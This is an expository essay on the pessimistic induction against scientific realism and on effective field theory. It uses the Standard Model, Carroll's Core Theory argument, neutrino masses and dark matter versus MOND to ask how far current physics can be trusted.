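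K. Brad Wray's 2013 reply is more damaging. Fahrbach's formula contains no date, so anyone could have used it while science was growing at that rate. Someone in 1890 could have calculated that seven-eighths of all scientific work was less than 60 years old, observed that the best theories of those years were still accepted, and wrongly concluded that they would last, including ether theory and Newtonian gravity. Alai (2021), in *How Should We Judge Current Scientific Theories?*, recalls a similar view from 1874, when Philipp von Jolly advised the young Max Planck against studying physics because almost everything in it was already known.

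Wray says the argument would also have failed in 1950, but his case for that date is weaker. Relativity and quantum mechanics date from the 60 years before 1950, and physicists still use both. Some views held in 1950 were later rejected. Most geologists thought that the continents did not move, and physicists thought that the laws of nature did not distinguish left from right, a view that experiments on radioactive decay refuted in 1957. But a forecast in 1950 that the central theories of physics would remain stable has done well so far. With one clear failure and one fair success, the past cases do not settle whether the same forecast is safe today.

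Psillos answers Wray in the Stanford Encyclopedia by denying that science is equally far from the truth at every date. If it were, he argues, general relativity would be as likely to be abandoned as Aristotle's crystalline spheres, which is absurd given the evidence. The point is fair, but by 1890 Newtonian gravity also had far better evidence than the crystalline spheres, and physicists still abandoned the gravitational force later.

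### Are present theories different in kind?

Some realists claim that present theories are supported by a different kind of evidence than past theories were, not just more of it. Gerald Doppelt argued in 2007 that our best theories meet standards of confirmation that their predecessors could not have met, because earlier scientists knew of fewer phenomena. A pessimist can reply that the best theories of the past also raised the standards of their day. Doppelt answers that standards change more slowly than theories, so we should not expect new standards soon.

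Alai has a better objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports from an earlier paper. If truth explains success only for recent theories, the novel predictions of older ones remain unexplained. A realist who limits the explanation in this way has no explanation for Le Verrier's successful prediction of Neptune, and has given up much of the no-miracles argument to defend its conclusion.

Park (2011), in *A Confutation of the Pessimistic Induction*, offers a more specific difference. Since about 1900, scientists in one field have had to make their theories fit those of neighbouring fields, which Park calls "neighbor constraint". Geologists who explained mountain fossils by Noah's flood had no physical method of dating rocks, but geologists now use radioactive decay. They also explain the magnetic stripes on the sea floor by combining plate movement with the physics of magnetism. Suppose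 three theories fit the evidence equally well and one of them is true. If a well-supported neighbouring theory rules out one of the false ones, the chance of picking the true one at random rises from a third to a half.

Being able to check a theory against neighbouring theories is a real advantage, but only if the neighbouring theories are right. In 1897 Kelvin used the physics of cooling to estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, which put pressure on geologists and biologists to shorten their histories. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old. Neighbouring theories can also share an assumption, and then their agreement doesn't test it. In 1890, astronomy, acoustics and the theory of gases fitted together partly because they all used Newton's mechanics.

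Park also argues that the old failures are very few compared with the twentieth-century posits that scientists still accept, from X-rays to DNA. Like Devitt's success ratio, Park's count includes many posits that have had little time to fail.

Both sides of the dispute appeal to new methods. Roush holds that scientists keep inventing new ways to investigate and evaluate, so the failures of earlier scientists who lacked these methods are largely irrelevant to us. Wray sees future methods as a threat to present theories. The telescope helped to overthrow the Earth-centred universe, and the microscope helped to discredit the spontaneous generation of life. Alai agrees that instruments nobody has imagined may do the same to present theories.

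Both can be right about different claims. A new instrument is most likely to overturn what a theory says about places nobody could observe before. Alai makes a similar point about scale. People start by studying things of ordinary size and speed, but nature turns out to work differently at very small sizes, high speeds and high energies. Each extension to new scales has therefore exposed some basic mistake in the old theory, while leaving it roughly right where people had tested it. Alai expects this to continue and concludes that current theories are truer than past ones but still partly false.

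Probing smaller distances requires more and more energy, which may one day be out of reach. A long period without revolutions could therefore mean either that the theory is true or that nobody can build the machine needed to refute it.

### What would license the induction?

Norton holds that an induction is good because of some fact about its subject, not because it follows a general rule. A few samples of bismuth that melt at 271 °C are enough to tell us that all bismuth does, because samples of an element are alike in this respect. The same number of wax samples would tell us much less, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

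An induction from caloric and the ether to the electron would need a similar fact about scientific theories. *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism* reports that Shech looked for one in 2019 in scientists' methods, their traits as investigators and their ways of explaining things, but found too much variety in each.

By contrast, medical trials have relevant features in common. Fahrbach cites a 2005 survey by John Ioannidis, which found that later studies had contradicted 16 per cent of a group of highly cited results and weakened another 16 per cent. The trials asked the same kind of question, used similar designs and were open to similar errors, such as small samples. We can therefore reasonably expect that a comparable share of today's results will not hold up, even though nobody can say which. A pessimistic induction can be sound when the cases are alike in relevant ways.

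Norton also objects, following Psillos, that the induction leaves out the evidence for present theories, such as the measured motions of galaxies for the expanding universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such evidence first-order. Second-order evidence concerns the reliability of science in general, and includes its past record. The two have to be weighed together, and Norton thinks the record deserves only a secondary role, as a reason for caution.

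In the earlier example, true theories succeed twenty times as often as false ones, so one success multiplies the odds in a theory's favour by 20. The odds begin at 1 to 49 and become 20 to 49, which is the 29 per cent already calculated. A second, independent success of the same kind would make them 400 to 49, or 89 per cent, and a third would take them above 99 per cent. A poor record lowers the starting odds, but a few such successes can overcome it.

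This argument works only if the successes are independent, and the pessimist has a strong case that they are not. Newton's theory passed thousands of tests in the solar system. After the first few, the rest further supported the accelerations it predicted but added little support for a force acting at a distance, because any theory that predicted nearly the same accelerations would have passed them too. Repeated success within one range of conditions makes further success in that range very probable, but it gives much less support to the theory's explanation of that success.

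### Fundamental physics alone

Pessimists can strengthen their argument by applying it to far fewer theories. Roush thinks Worrall's version of the challenge is better than the usual induction. A theory we now accept usually contradicts an earlier one, and the people who accepted the earlier theory also had evidence for it, so why expect a different outcome for ours? This challenge does not depend on a ratio or a random sample, and it is strongest for theories about what the world is ultimately made of, which Hesse had already identified as the most subject to radical change.

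Most of the objections are weaker when the induction covers only these theories. The induction no longer depends on turnover in a few unstable subjects, because the deepest accounts of light, gravity and matter have all changed. Nearly all of Fahrbach's stable theories are about other subjects. The closest are the conservation of mass-energy and E = mc², and neither describes what anything is made of. Mizrahi's accepted posits come largely from chemistry.

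The narrower induction may also rest on a background fact of the kind Norton asks for. Each of the old theories was supported by evidence from a limited range of sizes, speeds and energies, and its account of what is fundamental went beyond what its predictions required. Present physics has been tested over a much wider range, but that range is still limited, and its account of what is fundamental still goes beyond what its predictions require. These features explain why the earlier theories failed, so they give some reason to expect another failure.

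There are few cases, however. Since Descartes, physicists have explained gravity by vortices, then a force, then curved space-time. They have described light as particles, then waves in an ether, then fields, then quantum fields. Relativity or quantum theory accounts for three of these five changes. Five changes with so much in common are weak evidence for a rule, and they don't let us estimate when the next one will come.

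The induction also does not determine what kind of change to expect. Physicists have decided that some supposedly fundamental things, such as the ether, do not exist, and found that others, such as the atom, exist but are not fundamental. In the 1930s, physicists thought the proton was elementary. Later work showed that it is made of quarks, but an ordinary hydrogen atom still has one proton in its nucleus.

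## The Standard Model and general relativity within their tested range

Physicists have tested every fundamental theory over a limited range of energies, but they have built such limits into the theories themselves only since the 1970s. The Standard Model of particle physics describes all the known particles and every known force except gravity, which general relativity describes. Most particle physicists treat both as effective field theories, which they rely on only below some energy. Unlike Newton's theory of gravity, an effective field theory comes with an estimate of how its errors grow as energies approach that limit.

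In a quantum field theory, the basic things are fields that fill all of space, and particles are disturbances in them. A photon, for example, is the smallest possible disturbance of the electromagnetic field at a given frequency. James Fraser's *Towards a Realist View of Quantum Field Theory* notes that the predicted and measured strengths of the electron's magnetism agree to better than one part in a trillion, which is the best-known example of such a theory's accuracy. Anyone who believes any scientific theory should presumably believe this one, but for decades it was unclear exactly what believing it involved.

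### Leaving out the highest energies

The calculations gave infinite answers. To find how likely two electrons are to scatter off each other, physicists add up all the ways it could happen, including those that involve short-lived "virtual" particles of any energy, however high, and the total is infinite. In the late 1940s physicists learned to absorb the infinities into the measured values of masses and charges. This procedure, renormalization, gave excellent predictions, but Richard Feynman, who helped invent it, called it "a dippy process" (quoted in Ruetsche 2025, *A Problem of Scale*).

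In the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson found a physical reason for it to work. His method, the renormalization group, goes like this.

1. Choose a high energy Λ, the cutoff, and leave out all variations of the fields above it. Higher energy means shorter wavelength, so this also leaves out fine detail. A cutoff of 1 TeV (a trillion electronvolts) removes details smaller than about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.
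2. Choose a lower energy, and average over all the variations between it and Λ. The average changes the masses and charges that govern the slower variations that remain.
3. The averaging also produces new interactions among the remaining fields. Include every kind that the theory's symmetries allow. There are infinitely many.
4. Sort the interactions by how quickly their effects shrink at low energies. At energy E, an interaction of "dimension" d has an effect proportional to (E/Λ)^(d−4). Only a few kinds have a dimension of 4 or less, and these dominate when E is far below Λ.

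The power d − 4 comes from the units. Physicists define a field theory by a formula called its Lagrangian, in which every term must have units of energy to the fourth power. If the fields in a term have units of energy to the power d, its coefficient must have units of energy to the power 4 − d. When Λ is the only relevant energy, the coefficient is therefore c/Λ^(d−4), where c is a number without units.

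Fraser describes a simpler version of the averaging, which uses a grid of arrows that point up or down. Each step replaces every block of arrows with a single arrow that points the way most of them did, and adjusts the forces between arrows so that the grid behaves the same on a large scale. After enough steps, grids that began with very different forces look alike. Joseph Polchinski proved a similar result in 1984 for simple quantum fields with weak interactions, and physicists think it holds for the Standard Model too.

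### Fermi's theory of beta decay

Enrico Fermi's theory of 1934 is an early example of a theory with a built-in limit. In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Fermi had all four particles interact at a single point, with a strength given by one constant, G. Each of the four fields supplies one and a half powers of energy, so the interaction has dimension six, and G must be 1 divided by the square of an energy. From its measured value, that energy is 293 GeV. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts.)

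In Fermi's theory, the factor (E/293 GeV)² controls how readily a neutrino interacts with an electron in a collision of energy E. At low energies the factor is tiny, which is why most neutrinos pass straight through the Earth. At several hundred GeV the theory gives probabilities greater than 1, which are impossible. Physicists could therefore work out from experiments at a few million electronvolts that the theory must fail by the time the energy is about 100,000 times higher.

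It failed somewhat sooner. The particles do not meet at a point but exchange a W boson, a particle with a mass of 80 GeV that physicists discovered in 1983. Where Fermi's theory has a constant proportional to 1/M², the later theory has 1/(M² − q²), where M is the mass of the W and q is roughly the energy it transfers. When q is small, this equals

(1/M²) × (1 + q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ + …).

Keeping only the first term, 1, gives Fermi's theory. In beta decay, q is about a million electronvolts, so the next term changes the result by only 1.5 parts in 10 billion. When q is close to M, the series no longer gives a useful approximation.

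The estimate of 293 GeV was more than three times too high because it was calculated with c = 1, whereas the W interacts with other particles more weakly than that value implies. An effective theory can therefore give an energy above which it cannot hold, but it does not rule out new particles at lower energies.

### A correction at 10 electronvolts

Many physicists expect the Standard Model to be a low-energy approximation to some deeper theory, as Fermi's theory is to the theory of the W boson. If the deeper theory includes new particles at 1 TeV, and they produce a dimension-six correction with c equal to 1, the correction would have the size shown in the table, relative to the main interactions.

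| Setting | Energy per particle (electronvolts) | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons in atoms | 10 | 10⁻²² |
| Fusion of heavy hydrogen | 18 million | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Well-studied collisions at the Large Hadron Collider | 100 billion | 10⁻² |

At 10 electronvolts, E/Λ is 10⁻¹¹, and its square is 10⁻²². An error of that proportion in the Earth–Sun distance would be about a seventh of the width of a hydrogen atom. The Standard Model also allows one kind of dimension-five correction, which mainly affects neutrinos. Gravity has its own corrections, with a cutoff near 10²⁸ electronvolts. For two bodies a metre apart, the first quantum correction to Newton's law is smaller than one part in 10⁶⁹.

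The estimate of 10⁻²² assumes that c is close to 1, which physicists expect but cannot prove. Collider experiments make this assumption less important. For the correction to reach 1 per cent in atoms, c would have to be 10²⁰. By the same formula, the correction in collisions at 100 billion electronvolts would then be 10¹⁸ times as large as the main interactions, and physicists would have detected it.

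A tiny correction can still matter if it allows something that would otherwise never happen. Fermi's interaction is about 10⁻¹¹ by this measure at a million electronvolts, yet it makes some nuclei radioactive and lets the Sun fuse hydrogen. An unknown interaction could make protons decay, though physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing one decay.

### Carroll's argument

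In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) uses effective field theory to argue that we completely know the laws of physics underlying everyday life. These laws make up the Core Theory, Frank Wilczek's name for the Standard Model together with general relativity for weak gravity. Gravity is weak in this sense everywhere except in black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars. The argument has six steps.

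1. We have good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is such a theory, and it agrees with all known data about everyday conditions.
3. Only two kinds of change would leave it a theory of this type: the known fields could behave differently, or there could be additional fields.
4. Any difference in behaviour that was large enough to matter would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective theories, and experiments also limit it.
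5. Experiments imply that the particles of any additional field are too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. We therefore have good reason to believe that we completely know the laws underlying everyday life.

Carroll defines everyday conditions by the energy of each particle when particles interact, not by the total energy of an object. A proton in a speeding bullet has about 0.01 electronvolts of energy from the bullet's motion, and breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6. To be safe, and to include the nuclear reactions in the Sun, Carroll sets the limit at a billion. Physicists have tested the Core Theory thoroughly up to about 100 billion. (The Large Hadron Collider reaches 10 trillion, but the quarks and gluons inside the colliding protons share that energy.)

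The first step relies on Steven Weinberg's argument that any theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and special relativity, if experiments far enough apart don't affect each other's results, and if it contains things that behave like particles at low energies. The fundamental theory might therefore be about strings or about a space-time made of separate points, and physicists would still find fields at the energies they can reach. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously, and the supporting arguments work only when fields are fairly weak. Experimenters have tested quantum mechanics and relativity to great accuracy, but as Carroll says, either could turn out to be only approximately right.

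### Searching for missing particles and forces

Carroll argues against additional particles using crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory. Suppose an unknown particle X affects electrons by exchanging another unknown particle, Y, with them. Nearly the same formula gives the probability of this interaction and the probability that an electron and a positron, its antiparticle, will annihilate to make a Y, which turns into an X and an anti-X. So if X can affect electrons, physicists can make it by colliding electrons with positrons at a high enough energy.

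Physicists can test for X without seeing it directly. The Z boson, a heavy relative of the W, decays faster when it can turn into more kinds of light particle, and faster decay widens the spread of its measured energy. At the Large Electron–Positron Collider near Geneva, physicists used this spread to count the kinds of neutrino and got 2.9840 ± 0.0082, which leaves no room for a fourth kind beyond the three already known. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 40 GeV interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so rarely that, although trillions pass through your body every second, only about one will hit an atom in it during your lifetime.

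That conclusion goes a little beyond the measurement, because the Z's decays reveal only particles that interact with the Z. Physicists look for other particles by searching for collisions in which some of the energy disappears, and Carroll cites these searches as well.

Particles heavier than about 100 GeV may be out of reach of present colliders, but they cannot be common. If their total mass exceeded that of dark matter, astronomers would have noticed their gravity. At 100 GeV each, there can be at most three per litre near the Earth, whereas a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules.

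The remaining possibility is a very light field that interacts too weakly for anyone to detect its particles but adds up to a noticeable force, as gravity does. Experimenters look for such a force by measuring the attraction between objects made of different materials. Limits collected in 2009 show that any new force with a range of a millimetre or more is less than a thousandth as strong as gravity. The gravitational attraction between two 70-kilogram people a metre apart equals the weight of about 0.03 milligrams. At a range of a thousandth of a millimetre, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity, which is still only 10⁻²⁷ times the strength of electromagnetism.

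### What the argument leaves out

Carroll expects physicists to find new particles and does not claim that physics is nearly finished. His argument does not cover dark matter, dark energy or the interiors of black holes. Nor does it cover the laws of chemistry, biology and economics, because knowing the rules for particles doesn't help much in understanding an economy. Carroll also accepts that the fundamental level may contain things nobody has imagined, as long as they look like the known fields at low energies.

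Carroll lists three loopholes. One is a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that the same particles would produce it in a brain but not in a cantaloupe. Nobody seems to have tested this carefully. The second is that the outcomes of quantum measurements, which physicists treat as random, follow some hidden pattern. The third is that the world is not entirely physical. Carroll thinks that anyone who prefers one of these should say exactly how the Core Theory's equation has to change.

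A physicist in 1890 might have made a similar claim for Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's equations and been wrong about everyday life. An important difference is that the heat capacity of air already conflicted with those theories, whereas nothing known to happen under everyday conditions conflicts comparably with the Core Theory. This agreement is less impressive for complicated things. Nobody can calculate what a living cell will do directly from the equations for its particles, so observations of cells have hardly tested those equations.

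### Realism below the cutoff

Some philosophers use the same physics to defend realism. Williams (2017) argues in *Scientific Realism Made Effective* that philosophers were wrong to call effective theories unfit for a realist interpretation. They usually interpreted a theory by supposing it true at every scale and asking what the world would then be like, but no physicist believes the Standard Model is true at every scale. Williams and Fraser propose believing only its claims about distances well above the cutoff.

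Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, presents this as an answer to Stanford's demand that realists say in advance which parts of a theory will last. Physicists can use the renormalization group to change the short-distance details of a theory they still use and see which of its other features change.

Some features fail this test. Physicists often impose a cutoff by replacing continuous space-time with a lattice, a grid of points a fixed distance apart. In four dimensions, a lattice theory meant to contain one kind of matter particle contains sixteen. The properties of the extra fifteen depend on the grid spacing, and Williams treats them as products of the method rather than particles that might exist.

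Fraser's main example of a feature that passes is a theory's long-distance correlations. These measure how closely the value of a field at one place and time is related to its value at another. At distances much longer than the cutoff length, they barely depend on what happens at very high energies, but changing them would ruin the theory's successful predictions about collisions. Fraser therefore expects any future theory to contain them in some form. Similarly, the theory of fluids is wrong about the atomic structure of water but right about how water flows.

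### Theories outside the survey

The renormalization group shows that many possible theories look the same at low energies, but the true theory may not be one of them. *Renormalization Group Realism* (Ruetsche 2018) argues that pessimism therefore only has to "retreat a level". The pessimist now claims that physicists may have missed a better kind of theory, rather than a better quantum field theory. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (Rosaler and Harlander 2018) quotes Ruetsche's complaint that the results have "a certain faux generality".

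The physics of 1890 shows how serious this objection is. Someone could have surveyed a wide range of alternatives to Newton's theory by adding small forces to it. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, writes out such a series for gravity. Newton's acceleration becomes

(GM/r²) × [1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + …],

where r₀ is a fixed length and the other new symbols are plain numbers. The first correction is equivalent to Wells's, which accounts for Mercury's extra advance. But no added force would make energy come in steps, so the survey would have missed quantum mechanics, which changed the predictions for air at room temperature as well as for extreme conditions.

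Fraser concedes that the renormalization group cannot refute this kind of scepticism by itself. One reply is that it has made physicists better at exploring alternatives than Maxwell's generation was, though the improvement is greatest for alternatives of a familiar kind. Another is Weinberg's folk theorem, which covers even theories that are not quantum field theories, provided they meet its four conditions. Fraser points out that a determined pessimist will doubt the conditions too. However, they are few, explicit and well tested, whereas physicists in 1890 had hardly noticed that they were assuming energy to be continuous. The remaining danger is that physicists today are also making an assumption they have not noticed.

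### Are the corrections really small?

All the main interactions of the Standard Model have dimension four or less, which is why renormalization works for it. Physicists explain this limit by saying that interactions of higher dimension weaken as one averages down to low energies. In a separate objection, Ruetsche (2025) asks where this weakening comes from.

To compare interactions that have different units, physicists multiply each coefficient by a power of the cutoff to get a plain number, and they lower the cutoff as they average. Even if Fermi's G stays the same, it becomes 0.07 when multiplied by the square of 80 GeV and about 10⁻¹¹ when multiplied by the square of 1 MeV. If they used a fixed energy instead of the cutoff, the number would not shrink. Ruetsche doubts that this choice, made for convenience, can explain a fact about the world.

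The choice has a physical reason, however. How readily neutrinos interact depends on their energy as well as on G, and low-energy neutrinos pass through more matter than high-energy ones. If physicists converted G using a fixed energy, the energy dependence would reappear later in the calculation.

Ruetsche adds that the explanation seems to prove too much, because Fermi's theory is a standard example of an effective theory and its interaction has dimension six. But the explanation requires only that such interactions be weak at low energies, and Fermi's is weak there. It dominates beta decay because no stronger interaction turns neutrons into protons. The objection is a good reason not to say that every low-energy theory must be renormalizable, but it does little to undermine the estimate of 10⁻²².

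### What is there to believe in?

Rivat accepts that effective theories help realists decide what not to believe, but has trouble finding anything for them to believe instead. Fraser's long-distance correlations are one candidate. If they are correlations between parts of a field, we still need to know what the field is. If they are only numbers, an antirealist can accept them as a summary of what detectors would record. Averaging over high energies also multiplies the correlations by a factor, so they are not quite as independent of the method as Fraser suggests.

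Rivat thinks particles are no better. The averaging mixes different kinds of particle together unless they are too far apart to interact, and quarks never get that far apart. A field on a lattice has a definite structure, but many different lattices give the same predictions, and nothing favours one over the others. A continuous field avoids that problem, but it has a value at every point, so it has structure at distances where the theory is unreliable.

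Rivat argues that a continuous field is not even approximately like a lattice, because it has infinitely many more independent parts. This standard seems too strict. It would also make treating water as a continuous fluid infinitely far from the truth, although that treatment correctly describes where the water is and how fast it moves. Rivat's own suggestion to call a description true or false only relative to a range of distances helps here. "Water is continuous" would then be true at the scale of a bucket and false at the scale of a molecule.

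Dougherty's *Effective and selective realisms* shows that realists also disagree about what the cutoff is for. The problem arises with light, because a photon can have only two independent polarisations and a simple cutoff lets others into the calculation. The probabilities of all possible outcomes then no longer add up to 1, even at low energies. Physicists avoid this with other methods, such as calculating in a variable number of dimensions and setting the number to four at the end. Nobody defends the simple cutoff for light, and Dougherty uses it only to ask on what grounds a realist can reject it.

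The answer depends on how a realist reads the mathematics. Dougherty's conservative realists first take a theory's mathematics literally and then believe only the claims that do not depend on the cutoff. In electromagnetism, different mathematical potentials can describe the same physical situation, and some contain high-energy variations that others lack. A conservative can therefore say that a cutoff on potentials makes no sense, but must then wait for a new version of the theory that describes each situation only once. A radical realist looks at how physicists use the mathematics before deciding what it describes. Physicists add a field to keep track of potentials that describe the same situation, which lets them impose a cutoff consistently. Dougherty prefers the radical view but admits that it may not always give a single answer about what a theory describes.

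All these proposals also inherit the problem of what quantum mechanics describes, since physicists still disagree about what happens during a measurement. Ladyman and Lorenzetti report in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism* that Fraser and Vickers have tried to state a realism about ordinary quantum mechanics that is compatible with all the main realist interpretations. A realist who believes only what those interpretations share has fewer beliefs to give up if one of them turns out wrong, but can say less about what exists.

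### Can space-time have a cutoff?

Gravity is a harder case for effective realism. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime? (2023)* applies effective realism to the effective theory of quantum gravity and argues that the general strategy faces important challenges. It examines whether realists can obtain an account of space-time geometry at small but accessible scales.

One difficulty for effective realists is that they sort a theory's claims by distance, which requires a standard of distance. Space-time provides a fixed standard for electrons and light, but in general relativity the geometry that determines distances is itself the field, so averaging over its short-distance variations requires some other standard. When gravity is weak, physicists such as Carroll use a flat space-time as the standard and treat gravity as a small disturbance of it, which works well for calculations. But Einstein removed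 fixed backgrounds from physics, so a realist has reason not to believe in the flat background used to decide what else to believe.

### What a new theory would keep

Fermi's theory is a good test of effective realism because we know what replaced it. In 1934 an effective realist would have believed in the four particles, including the neutrino, which nobody detected until 1956, and in an interaction of strength G between them. They would have suspended judgement about whether the particles meet at a point and whether protons and neutrons have smaller parts. This would have been good advice, because the particles are still part of physics, while the W boson has replaced the meeting point and protons and neutrons are now known to be made of quarks.

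The advice would have failed in one respect, because Fermi shared the assumption, refuted in 1957, that nature treats left and right alike. Physicists include every interaction that a theory's symmetries allow, so if they assume a symmetry that nature lacks, they leave out interactions that matter at all energies, including low ones.

An effective theory can also make the right predictions while describing the wrong kind of thing. In Rivat's series for gravity, a single extra term of the right size gives Einstein's value for the perihelion advance of every planet, not just Mercury. Yet the series keeps Newton's force and absolute time. If astronomers had adopted it in 1900, they could not have learned from its success whether gravity is a force or the curvature of space-time. The Standard Model's extra terms could likewise absorb the effects of a deeper theory that has no fields.

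Effective field theory therefore gives much more support to claims about what experiments will find than to claims about what exists. It supports predictions even in untested situations, if the energies are low enough and Weinberg's conditions hold. For unobservable things, it supports believing that something has the electron's mass, charge and spin and interacts as electrons do, but it leaves open what that something ultimately is. An antirealist can still decline to believe even this, because the renormalization group shows which claims about electrons are insensitive to unknown physics, not that those claims are true. Evidence that they are true has to come from elsewhere, as it did for molecules when Perrin got similar values for Avogadro's number from unrelated methods.

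## What current physics is known to leave out

Experiments and observations show that current physics is incomplete, without any induction over the history of science. Neutrinos have mass, contrary to the original Standard Model, and astronomers observe gravitational effects that the known particles cannot produce. History matters more when physicists ask how to fill such a gap. They can posit a new object, as astronomers did when they predicted Neptune to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, or change a law, as Einstein did when he used general relativity to explain an anomaly in Mercury's.

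### Neutrinos with mass

The neutrino itself was first proposed to explain missing energy. In beta decay the electron comes out with less energy than the nucleus loses, and the shortfall varies from one decay to the next. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy in individual decays. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle carries off the difference, and experimenters later detected it.

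In the original Standard Model, neutrinos have no mass. A particle such as the electron gets its mass from an interaction that links its left-handed and right-handed forms, which spin in opposite directions relative to their motion. Experiments had found only left-handed neutrinos, so physicists did not include right-handed ones in the theory, and without them neutrinos could not get mass in this way.

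Neutrinos come in three types, named after the electron and its two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau. Each type is a mixture of three states with definite masses. As a neutrino travels, the waves for different masses drift out of step, so a neutrino that began as one type may arrive as another. If all the masses were zero, the waves would stay in step and nothing would change. For two types, the probability of a change is

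P = sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δm² L/E),

where θ measures how strongly the states mix, Δm² is the difference between the squared masses in square electronvolts, L is the distance in kilometres and E is the energy in GeV.

Cosmic rays produce muon neutrinos in the atmosphere all around the Earth. Those that reach a detector from overhead have travelled about 15 kilometres, and those from below nearly 13,000. If the difference between the squared neutrino masses (Δm²) is 0.0025 eV² and the energy is 1 GeV, only about 0.2 per cent of those from overhead should have changed type. Over the longer distance, the probability of a change rises and falls many times, and if the mixing is strong, about half should have changed. In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande experiment in Japan reported that about half the muon neutrinos from below were missing.

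The Sun provided separate evidence. From the late 1960s, Raymond Davis detected only about a third of the electron neutrinos that astronomers expected from it, but the theory of the Sun might have been wrong. In 2001 and 2002 the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, which could also count all three types together, found the expected total, which meant that about two-thirds of the electron neutrinos had changed type on the way to Earth.

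Neutrino oscillations give only the differences between the neutrinos' squared masses, which are about 0.000075 and 0.0025 square electronvolts. If the lightest neutrino has no mass, the other two have masses of about 0.009 and 0.050 electronvolts, so the three masses must add up to at least 0.059 electronvolts. In 2025 the KATRIN experiment in Germany, which looks for the effect of neutrino mass on electrons from decaying tritium, reported an upper limit of 0.45 electronvolts for a single neutrino.

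One way to explain neutrino mass is to add right-handed neutrinos, which would not be affected by any of the Standard Model's forces. Another is to add the dimension-five interaction that effective field theory allows. If its coefficient is close to 1, a neutrino mass of 0.05 electronvolts implies new physics at roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ GeV. This interaction would make neutrinos their own antiparticles. It would also break the rule that the number of electrons, neutrinos and their relatives, minus the number of their antiparticles, never changes. Experimenters are looking for a rare nuclear decay that would break this rule.

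The original theory was therefore wrong on one point, but this doesn't cast doubt on the existence of electrons or even neutrinos. It also failed where effective field theory gave reason to expect it might. Steven Weinberg pointed out in 1979 that the dimension-five interaction would give neutrinos tiny masses.

### Dark matter

Ordinary matter makes up 4.9 per cent of the universe's total energy, dark matter 26.8 per cent and dark energy 68.3 per cent (Schilling 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*).

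A star's orbital speed v and its distance r from the galaxy's center give the mass M inside its orbit, because v² = GM/r. If a galaxy's mass were concentrated where its light is, gas four times as far out should move half as fast. Vera Rubin and others found in the 1970s that the speed hardly falls with distance. An orbit four times as large must therefore enclose about four times as much mass, although it encloses little more light.

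The cosmic microwave background, light from when the universe was about 380,000 years old, provides evidence for dark matter that does not depend on measurements of galaxies. Its temperature varies from place to place by about one part in 100,000, so the gas that released it was almost perfectly even. Gravity has since magnified such unevenness roughly a thousandfold. If there were only ordinary matter, its density would still vary by only a few per cent, and there would be no galaxies. Dark matter could begin clumping earlier because light does not push on it, and the ordinary gas later fell into the clumps.

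Astronomers can also map mass by how much it bends light. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters of galaxies have passed through each other, and the collision slowed the hot gas that makes up most of their ordinary matter. The bending of light from more distant galaxies shows that most of the mass did not slow down with the gas.

If dark matter consists of particles, they should occasionally strike an atomic nucleus, and experimenters look for these collisions in tanks of liquid xenon deep underground. They report upper limits on the cross-section, the effective target area that a proton or neutron presents to the particle. *Hunting dark matter* (2026) reports that the limit from the LZ experiment in South Dakota reaches 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres for a particle of 40 GeV, which is 10⁻²² of a proton's actual cross-sectional area. A particle that exchanged Z bosons with nuclei at full strength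 would have a cross-section of about 10⁻³⁹ square centimetres, so experiments ruled it out long ago. The limits are much looser for lighter particles, which give a nucleus a weaker kick. At 3 GeV, the leading limit is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴³ square centimetres, from the PandaX-4T experiment in China.

These limits rule out some candidate particles but not dark matter itself, since xenon detectors would never register a particle that interacts only through gravity. Dark matter also need not be a new particle. It could consist of black holes formed in the universe's first second, although observations leave only a narrow range of masses in which they could account for all of it.

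The main rival to dark matter is modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, a change to Newton's law that Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. In MOND, the true acceleration is √(g a₀) when the acceleration g that Newton's law predicts is far below a₀, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared.

1. Far from the centre of a galaxy of mass M, g is GM/r², so the true acceleration is √(GMa₀)/r.
2. A circular orbit at speed v requires an acceleration of v²/r.
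3. Equating the two gives v⁴ = GMa₀, and the distance r has dropped out.

The speed is then the same at every large distance and depends only on the visible mass. For a visible mass of 60 billion Suns, the speed is about 176 kilometres per second, which is typical of such a galaxy. Milgrom also predicted how very faint galaxies would rotate before astronomers had measured their rotation well, and he was largely right.

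MOND therefore has the kind of novel success on which realists base their argument, and any theory of dark matter has to explain why such a simple formula works. But the formula works much less well outside single galaxies. Even with MOND, galaxy clusters must contain about twice as much matter as astronomers can see, and the formula makes no prediction for the microwave background because it is not relativistic. Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik built a relativistic version in 2021 that fits the background, but only by adding new fields that behave much like dark matter in the early universe, so changing the law has still introduced new entities.

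There is some historical reason to keep considering modified Newtonian dynamics, since Newton's law failed outside the range in which astronomers had tested it. The proposed change applies at accelerations below a₀, which is some 50,000 times smaller than Neptune's acceleration towards the Sun. But dark matter is more likely on present evidence, because about the same amount of it accounts for the microwave background, the growth of galaxies and the bending of light. Vulcan, the unseen planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, accounted for only one discrepancy.

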